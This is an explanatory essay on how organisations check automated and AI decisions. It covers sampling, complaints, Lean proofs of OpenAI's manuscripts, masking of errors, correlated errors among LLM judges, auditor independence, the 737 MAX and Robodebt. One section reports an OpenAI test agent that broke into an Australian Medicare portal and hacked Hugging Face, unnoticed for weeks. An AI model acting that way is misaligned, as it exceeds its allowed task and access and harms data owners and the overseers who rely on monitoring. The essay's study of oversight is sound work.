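Selective checking can't correct errors in cases that the selector wrongly classifies as safe. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined how two versions of the screening program, including the one MASAI used, scored women who turned out to have cancer. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader.

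Some of those tumours were probably too small to see at the time, or had not yet formed, so a second radiologist might not have found them either. But the newer version had improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding, not on those they were missing. It gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening and 44.5 percent of the interval cancers.

Screening programmes can discover such misses because a tumour eventually causes symptoms and a cancer registry records it. The small-claims office has no registry of wrong decisions. If it reviews only the 100 riskiest claims in each thousand, it cannot tell whether the other 900 still contain three errors or now contain thirty. It would also need to review a random sample of the claims that were not selected. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three errors if the selector still worked and about 33 if the number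 had risen tenfold, a difference too large to miss if the review is careful.

### Patrols and alarms

Organisations can also wait for somebody to report a problem. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz responded to the common complaint that the US Congress neglected its oversight of government agencies. They thought critics were looking only for "police patrols", in which Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's work, for example by holding hearings or commissioning studies. Congress can instead set up "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy.

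McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols take time on decisions that nobody minds and may miss those that do harm. Alarms bring in cases that matter to somebody, and the complainants and courts bear much of the burden. Laws are often vague, so complaints also show legislators what they had failed to specify. McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms would usually secure better compliance too, but supported this mainly with reasoning and examples rather than a comparison of results.

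An appeal against a benefit decision works like a fire alarm. It is effective if the person harmed knows something has gone wrong, can show it, and has enough at stake to make a complaint worthwhile. A claimant wrongly refused an advance meets the first condition because she knows she told the truth. The patient whose blood test Cigna refused to cover also met it because he received a bill, but Cigna expected only about one patient in twenty to appeal.

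Many victims cannot see the error. A woman whose radiologist missed her cancer goes home reassured. An applicant rejected by a hiring program does not know whether the successful candidate was better. A foreign claimant whose payment arrives a day late can't tell from her own case that DWP's model flags foreigners more often, because seeing that requires comparing many claimants. When an error, such as an overpayment, benefits the person affected, she may notice it and keep quiet, while the taxpayers who lose money don't know it happened.

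The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors. If a system makes 1,000 errors, one victim in ten notices, and one in twenty of those complains, the office receives five complaints. It would also receive five if there were only 100 errors and every victim noticed. Complaints also come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to make them, and some of those people are mistaken.

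Organisations can make alarms more sensitive by telling people that a program took part in a decision, giving reasons they can check and making appeals easy. But a better appeals form would not help the woman who went home reassured, because she could not recognise the error. An office that relies on complaints alone will hear least about such errors, so it needs patrols to find them.

### Outputs that are cheap to check

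So far, checking a decision has meant doing much of the work again, but some results are far easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication, without having to trust whoever found it.

Formal proof extends this to much harder problems. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps and accepted axioms by fixed rules, and a computer checks each step. People still have to trust Lean's checker, but the core program that accepts or rejects a proof is small enough for specialists to examine closely.

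Writing a formal proof takes extra work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent about 88 hours on a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. Anyone with the software can then check the formal proof again.

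A proof in ordinary mathematical prose offers no such shortcut. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, each with a complete Lean proof. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, but Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no such placeholders.

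OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, and the company warned that others might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, some because the proof needed repair and others because the claim was wrong or its conditions were unclear.

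Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn before anyone had checked them all, so the rest may still contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be right or repairable, but thought some of those without a Lean proof would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful paid service, and human experts cannot referee papers at that rate. The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have let readers start with results whose logic they did not need to check.

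Without a formal proof, readers rely on what they know about the author. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is a sensible way to save time, but it would also discard a correct proof by an unknown author. If the email included a Lean proof, he could check its logic without knowing anything about the sender.

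#### Whether it is the right statement

A computer can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean by convention treats 3 − 5 as 0 when working with the counting numbers, and any number divided by zero as 0. Someone who forgets this may translate a difficult claim into a formal statement that is easier to prove. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such as that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing.

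Someone who understands the subject therefore still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which usually takes much less work than reading the whole proof. A formal check also cannot establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof.

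Software developers have the same difficulty when they prove that a program meets its specification, because the specification may be wrong. Many decisions also have no specification precise enough for a proof. An office could formally verify that its program applies the payment formula correctly, but it could not prove in the same way that a claimant is honest. The program can still make its decision easier to check by citing the line in a bank statement that the decision depends on. An official can look up that line in seconds, but the program may have overlooked a more important one elsewhere.

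A correct proof is also weak evidence of how often its author succeeds. OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants it to publish those the model failed to solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), he also said that until others can use the model, people should treat claims that a single AI agent solved problems at the first attempt as unverified. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next problem needs to know about the failures, though a mathematician who only wants to use one theorem does not.

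### When correction hides the errors

An office can lose the same information by correcting its system's mistakes. Managers who see only the decisions that leave the office see the combined performance of the system and its reviewers. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper on systems in which AI programs delegate work to each other.

Let *r* be the share of decisions that the system gets right by itself and *s* the share of its errors that reviewers correct. If they review everything, the share of correct decisions that customers receive is

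*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*

In Azevedo's example, the system is right 66.7 percent of the time and reviewers correct 70 percent of its errors, so customers receive correct decisions 90 percent of the time. A manager who mistook 90 percent for the system's own accuracy would overestimate it by 35 percent and might decide that the reviewers were unnecessary. Without them, the share of wrong decisions would rise from 10 to 33 percent.

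Masking also makes a decline in the system's accuracy harder to notice. The more errors reviewers catch, the less managers can learn about the system from the final results. If reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, only 30 percent of any increase in errors reaches customers. If the system's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 50 percent, the accuracy of the final results would fall only from 90 to 85 percent.

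The same model gives the amount of checking needed to reach a quality target. If a system is right a share *r* of the time and reviewers correct a share *s* of the errors they examine, checking a random share *k* of decisions raises the proportion of correct ones to *r* + (1 − *r*)*sk*. In Azevedo's example, the system is right 55 percent of the time and reviewers correct 65 percent of the errors they examine. To get 80 percent of decisions right, they would have to review at least 85 percent of them. They could not reach a target of 85 percent, because even reviewing everything would raise the share only to about 84 percent. Checking a small sample therefore cannot make a weak system good enough. Choosing the riskiest decisions to check would reduce the amount of review needed, but it would not raise the 84 percent ceiling.

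Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction, and using only the uncorrected results to decide how much independence to give a system. In his simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave the system 36 percent more authority than its own performance justified. The simulations rest on the same assumptions as the equations, so they check the model's internal logic. He did not test the theory in a working organisation. The model also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, which outnumber the errors reviewers fix in the small-claims office.

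An accurate record of the system's own errors is hard to keep because reviewers record only the errors they catch. If the small-claims reviewer corrects six errors in a thousand decisions, the managers can infer that the system made ten only if they know she catches 60 percent of them. If her catch rate fell to 30 percent while the system's error rate doubled, she would still record six corrections, but the number of errors she missed would rise from four to 14.

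## Who checks the checker

A manager who wants to know how many errors the small-claims reviewer misses can have a colleague recheck some of the reviewer's files. But the colleague may miss errors too, so the manager might want a third person to check the colleague. Whether a supervisor is a person, a program or an institution, either somebody else supervises it or people have to trust it.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. Brennan (*Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, 2000) calls this the central normative question in public choice theory, which applies economics to politics. He quotes David Hume's maxim that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. If that includes the people who enforce the constitution, any enforcers added to check them must be supposed knaves too.

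### Guardians who need guardians

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) gives a sociological account of this regress. People entrust their savings, health and safety to strangers they cannot instruct, watch or punish. They are willing to do so partly because "guardians" such as licensing boards, auditors, inspectors and insurers check those strangers on their behalf. But the guardians are also strangers who know more than the people they protect and work out of sight, so they have much the same opportunities for abuse as those they oversee.

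Payment makes this worse, because a company hires and pays the accountants who audit it. Shapiro noted that one client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, and the firm might lose that client if it wrote an honest but damaging report. Firms that compete for clients also have a reason to apply softer standards.

A guarantee can make people less careful. Shapiro describes swindlers who told investors that an insurance company protected their money. The insurer had no assets, and the swindlers often ran it themselves, but the promise of protection persuaded people who might otherwise not have invested.

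Shapiro's answer to who guards the guardians is "Trust does." Each failure leads to new controls, and the people who run them must be trusted in turn. She also asks why, if guardians have so many chances to cheat, they so rarely do. Nobody knows how much abuse goes undetected, but her question suggests that guardians often behave well for reasons other than fear of being checked themselves.

### The tools behind a program

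Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer can run. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) pointed out that someone who reads the source code has not inspected the compiler. If somebody has tampered with the compiler, the finished program may do things that appear nowhere in its source. An inspector could examine the compiler too, but other tools produced it, and all of them run on hardware that somebody else designed.

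Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. Most organisations could not write all their own software, so for them this means choosing suppliers carefully.

In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed how to test a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with another compiler and comparing the results. The second compiler need not be perfectly trustworthy, because the test misses tampering only if both compilers are compromised in matching ways, which is unlikely if unconnected people made them. Two doubtful tools can therefore provide good evidence, as long as they do not fail in the same way.

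### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose that a machine gets 20,000 out of a million decisions wrong and a second program checks every decision. If the checker's weaknesses are unrelated to the machine's and it misses 10 percent of the errors, 2,000 remain. If it shares the machine's weaknesses and misses 60 percent, 12,000 remain.

The two checkers could each catch 90 percent of errors in a general test, because they differ only on the errors that this particular machine makes. To measure that difference, the buyer has to take a sample of the machine's real decisions, establish carefully which are wrong, and count how many of those each checker passed.

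The tendency to fail on the same cases can be expressed as a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if one program's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. If both programs err in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that the second is wrong about a case that the first got wrong is

*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that the checker decides each case itself and raises an alarm when it disagrees with the machine. If each case has only two possible answers, the checker misses every error that it repeats. With *p* at 2 percent, the results are:

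| Correlation | Share of the machine's errors that the checker repeats | Errors that get through, per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 400 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4,300 |
| 0.56 | 57% | 11,400 |

Even a modest correlation multiplies the undetected errors by more than ten. The checker's own accuracy is the same in all three rows.

#### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers have long hoped to get independent checks by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control its wing flaps. The method assumes that teams who work separately will make different mistakes.

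*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The specification was for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

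Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers worked this out from the angle between the points but independently forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Such shared faults may occur because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves the common ones.

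Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while three programs chosen at random and put to a vote would have failed about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the safety of using three versions, although using them was still the right decision.

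Most of the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had little professional experience, and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result held for all software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Testing cannot establish whether versions of the most critical software fail independently, and *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, finds the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

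The cost of writing every program several times used to limit N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

#### Language models that agree when they are wrong

If language models write the versions or check each other's work, it matters whether they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and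 so did the most accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

Comparing the models' agreement with random choice makes it look more significant than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Researchers have also found mistakes in this question set's answer key. When the key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. These problems may explain some of the agreement, but a supervisor who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes still has reason to worry.

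Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. A model that grades answers by comparing them with its own will mark a wrong answer correct if it made the same mistake. The graders therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A weaker model is therefore a poor judge of how much more accurate a stronger one is.

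Adding more judges does not help much if they share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two responses was better. They made ten judges from five freely available models, each with two sets of instructions, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. The number of independent judges who would provide as much statistical information as *n* correlated ones is

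*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By this formula, these ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes the precision of a panel's average vote, not how often the majority is right, but it shows why a ten-to-nil vote can be weaker evidence than it looks.

Three of the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Each came from a different company, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Wrong labels could account for some of this, since judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the labels hardly affected the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But those judges made many more errors of their own, so this finding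 is weak evidence about the leading models.

A judge that makes different mistakes from the others is of limited use if it makes too many. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent evidence. But on one of the two test sets, the three leading models voting alone were right slightly more often than the mixed panel, at 93.3 percent against 91.5.

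A checker may make the same errors as the system it checks even when the two are different kinds of program. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and "decision models", another kind of automated judge. The data could not show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement between the human raters.

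A checker that uses different evidence is more likely to find what the machine missed. A second model that reads the same claim form may make the same wrong assumption about the claimant's income, but a query to her bank can correct it. Similarly, a program that checks formal proofs is useful because it applies fixed rules and does not judge whether an argument looks plausible. A human reviewer brings different evidence too, but she may repeat the machine's errors if she sees its answer first.

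### Audits that check the paperwork

Institutions have to deal with dishonest or careless checkers as well as mistaken ones. A common response is to make everyone keep records and have someone inspect them. British governments had applied this to schools, hospitals and the police, and O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, criticised the new safeguards for measuring the wrong things. She also thinks there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, because every safeguard ultimately depends on trust.

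The officials who chose performance indicators preferred those that were easy to measure. A school judged on its pass rate has reason to choose the examination board that sets easier papers, even if that board's course is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list fastest by doing quick operations first, even if its patients need other operations more. Recording their work also takes time that teachers, doctors and police officers could have spent doing it.

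O'Neill argued that if the new accountability worked, public trust should have revived, yet reports of mistrust kept growing. This is the weakest part of her case. Earlier in the same lectures, she argued that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, since people keep using the hospitals and police they say they distrust. Her examples of distorted incentives are more convincing, although she does not measure the harm those incentives did.

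Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, summarise O'Neill as holding that trust is worth studying only together with trustworthiness. Accountability should therefore give people evidence that a particular institution is honest, competent and reliable, so that they can place their trust well. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor* similarly distinguishes attitudes towards a profession from judgements about individuals. Someone may distrust auditors in general and still have good reasons to trust one of them.

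In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power called the spread of such inspection the "audit explosion". He argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's own systems of control rather than the work itself. This is reasonable, since an auditor who repeated all the work would cost as much as the people who did it. But an organisation can keep excellent records of bad work. A doctor signed every claim that Cigna's program rejected, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong.

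The EU's AI Act has the same problem. Ho and Caals describe its requirements as proxies for trustworthiness, which regulators can check more easily than trustworthiness itself. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the Act also lets companies assess whether the systems they provide meet the requirements.

Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. In a 2023 article he proposed to "institutionalise distrust" in them, as democracies do with politicians. Voters do not have to establish that a president is honest if her term is limited, she must give reasons for her decisions, and courts can overturn them. Laux would apply similar rules to the people who oversee AI, for example by giving them temporary mandates and having them decide in groups.

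Laux derives these principles from democratic theory, not from tests on overseers. Group decisions in particular may achieve little if the members work together, since two-person flight crews missed as many events as people working alone. But his approach does not depend on finding an overseer who needs no checking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every American airliner. It has too few engineers to examine each part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the FAA's staff do, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers.

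Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had withheld a finding from a 2012 simulator test from the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also described several occasions on which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not pass on what they knew. In a survey Boeing conducted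 in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's supervision of Boeing also had weaknesses. According to the committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change had not heard of it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

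Bad assumptions by Boeing's engineers and the company's hurry to compete with Airbus were also causes. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became steadily safer. But delegation meant that Boeing designed the aircraft, employed many of the people who approved it and controlled most of what the FAA knew about it. There were several layers of checking on paper, but Boeing's interests influenced all of them.

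Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from signing off each new 737 MAX as fit to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors handling the other weeks.

### Outside checks on AI developers

Like Boeing, AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone who might check them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators from other organisations should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

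An outside tester of a finished product cannot see the company's internal test results, the versions it decided not to release, or how it uses its own models. An embedded evaluator could see all of these if the company let her, but she would depend on it for access and might come to share its outlook. Both promises are less than a month old, so there are no results to judge yet.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who examines only internal controls, as in the audits Power described, can tell outsiders whether a company follows its own procedures.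 An auditor who also tested the models could tell them more.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 instead makes outside checks a legal requirement. Unlike a promise, a legal duty remains when it becomes inconvenient for the company, and a regulator can punish a company that hides something. But requiring a company to hire an auditor does not make the auditor independent. Under all three arrangements, the public sees only what the company or the evaluator publishes, and would rely on the evaluator much as the Polish benefit claimant relies on the IMA.

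An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and have other engineers repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

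The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, so better incentives and some rechecking were enough to make many of them more honest.

### Whether the regress ever ends

O'Neill says that at some point people just have to trust. This need not be a serious problem, because a manager learns something from a recheck even if the person who does it is fallible. The manager can therefore have some confidence in a reviewer without first verifying her supervisor, that supervisor's supervisor and so on. Adding levels of review need not raise the cost without limit either. If each level rechecks a tenth of the work of the level below at the same cost per case, the total never exceeds about 1.11 times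 the cost of the first level (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …).

Adding more levels of supervision is of little use if everyone in them wants to hide the same thing. Having parties with different interests check each other can be more effective, because every checker is then also checked. James Madison defended the American constitution this way in 1788, arguing that ambition must counteract ambition. Similarly, observers from rival parties watch the same ballots in an election count, and neither party has to be honest as long as each wants to expose the other's cheating. Voters still have to trust that the parties are not colluding, but that is easier to believe than that every official is honest.

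Regulators can check one another only if each can see the evidence and act on what it finds. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and European regulators did so on the 12th. The FAA said on the 12th that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on the 13th. Foreign regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, and they could keep the aircraft out of their own airspace. Before the crashes, however, they had largely accepted the FAA's certification, so their approval had added little independent evidence that the aircraft was safe.

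Rival AI companies have an interest in exposing each other's failures, but they cannot see each other's internal tests, and all of them may prefer lenient auditors. Governments, insurers and large customers have different interests and could demand access. Opposed interests also protect better against concealment than against honest mistakes. Two companies may be eager to find each other's failures and still build models that make the same errors, and neither will expose an error that its own model also fails to detect.

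## What happens when nobody is checking

An undetected error keeps doing harm for as long as the system runs. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong makes 50 bad decisions a day. With the same error rate, it makes 100 bad decisions if somebody stops it after two days and about 36,500 if it runs for two years.

### How harm accumulates

Suppose that a system makes *N* decisions a day, that a fault spoils a share *q* of them, and that each bad decision costs *L*. If the fault lasts for *T* days, the total harm is

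*N* × *q* × *L* × *T*

*T* includes the detection time and the time people then take to act. Halving *T* does as much good as halving the error rate. The formula also counts every day equally, which can understate the harm from delay. An office can refund money it wrongly took last week, but it can't easily restore a house that someone sold to pay the demand.

With random checks, the average number of bad decisions a system makes before reviewers catch one doesn't depend on how common the fault is. If an office checks 1 percent of decisions and its reviewers recognise 60 percent of the errors they see, each bad decision has a 0.6 percent chance of being caught, so the average is about 167. Reaching that number takes a little over three days if the system makes 50 bad decisions a day and more than five months if it makes one a day, but the number of people harmed is the same. The fault still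 continues if the reviewer just corrects the file and doesn't recognise the error as a sign of a wider problem.

Four failures lasted very different lengths of time. A faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, traded wildly for 45 minutes. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from benefit recipients who often owed nothing. Britain's Post Office prosecuted its branch managers on evidence from its faulty accounting system, Horizon.

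| | Time until discovery or correction | Who had earlier evidence | What exposed it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Staff who received automated emails | The trades themselves | Over $460 million |
| Medicare portal | 54 days or less | OpenAI, in its records of the agent's work | A review after another break-in | Access to non-public files |
| Robodebt | Over four years | Government lawyers and tribunal members | A court challenge | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts |
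| Horizon | About 20 years | Post Office and Fujitsu staff | A lawsuit by 555 branch managers | Over 900 convictions |

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital relied on a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. In 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one server, and no other technician checked, as Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when it had filled the customer's request, but Knight had since moved that feature and had not retested the code.

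On 1 August the server began sending orders without stopping. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of more than $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them, although the SEC considered them a chance to fix the problem in time. Once trading started, staff could see that something was wrong but not what was causing it. They removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made those servers fail too.

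People noticed this fault quickly, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute, and even a good supervisor is too slow to prevent an enormous loss at that rate. The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls at the last point before its orders reached the market. An automatic limit there could have stopped the trading before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

### The Medicare files

OpenAI was relying on its agent to stay within the task it had set of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the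 usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company found it while reviewing old test and training runs, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

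OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, so the known harm was small. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had kept access or taken sensitive data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

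Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounded if they used the internet in unintended ways. He said this had let the company report a later hack to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If so, monitoring greatly shortened the delay, although it did not prevent the hack.

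In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to penalise them. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A duty to report could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found, the duty would not by itself have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

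### Robodebt

Robodebt relied on a calculation called income averaging. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only a yearly figure. The program divided that figure evenly across the year and looked for fortnights in which people seemed to have earned more than they had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigns her A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly. Anyone who tried the method on a seasonal worker would have seen the fault.

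Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but under Robodebt, people largely had to disprove the debts themselves. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. *Accountability and justice*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, estimates that it raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million.

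The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the public was already criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, when about two-thirds of its lifetime was still to come. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But these decisions applied only to the people who had appealed, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. More sampling would have achieved little, because the people in charge already had evidence that the method was faulty and did not act on it.

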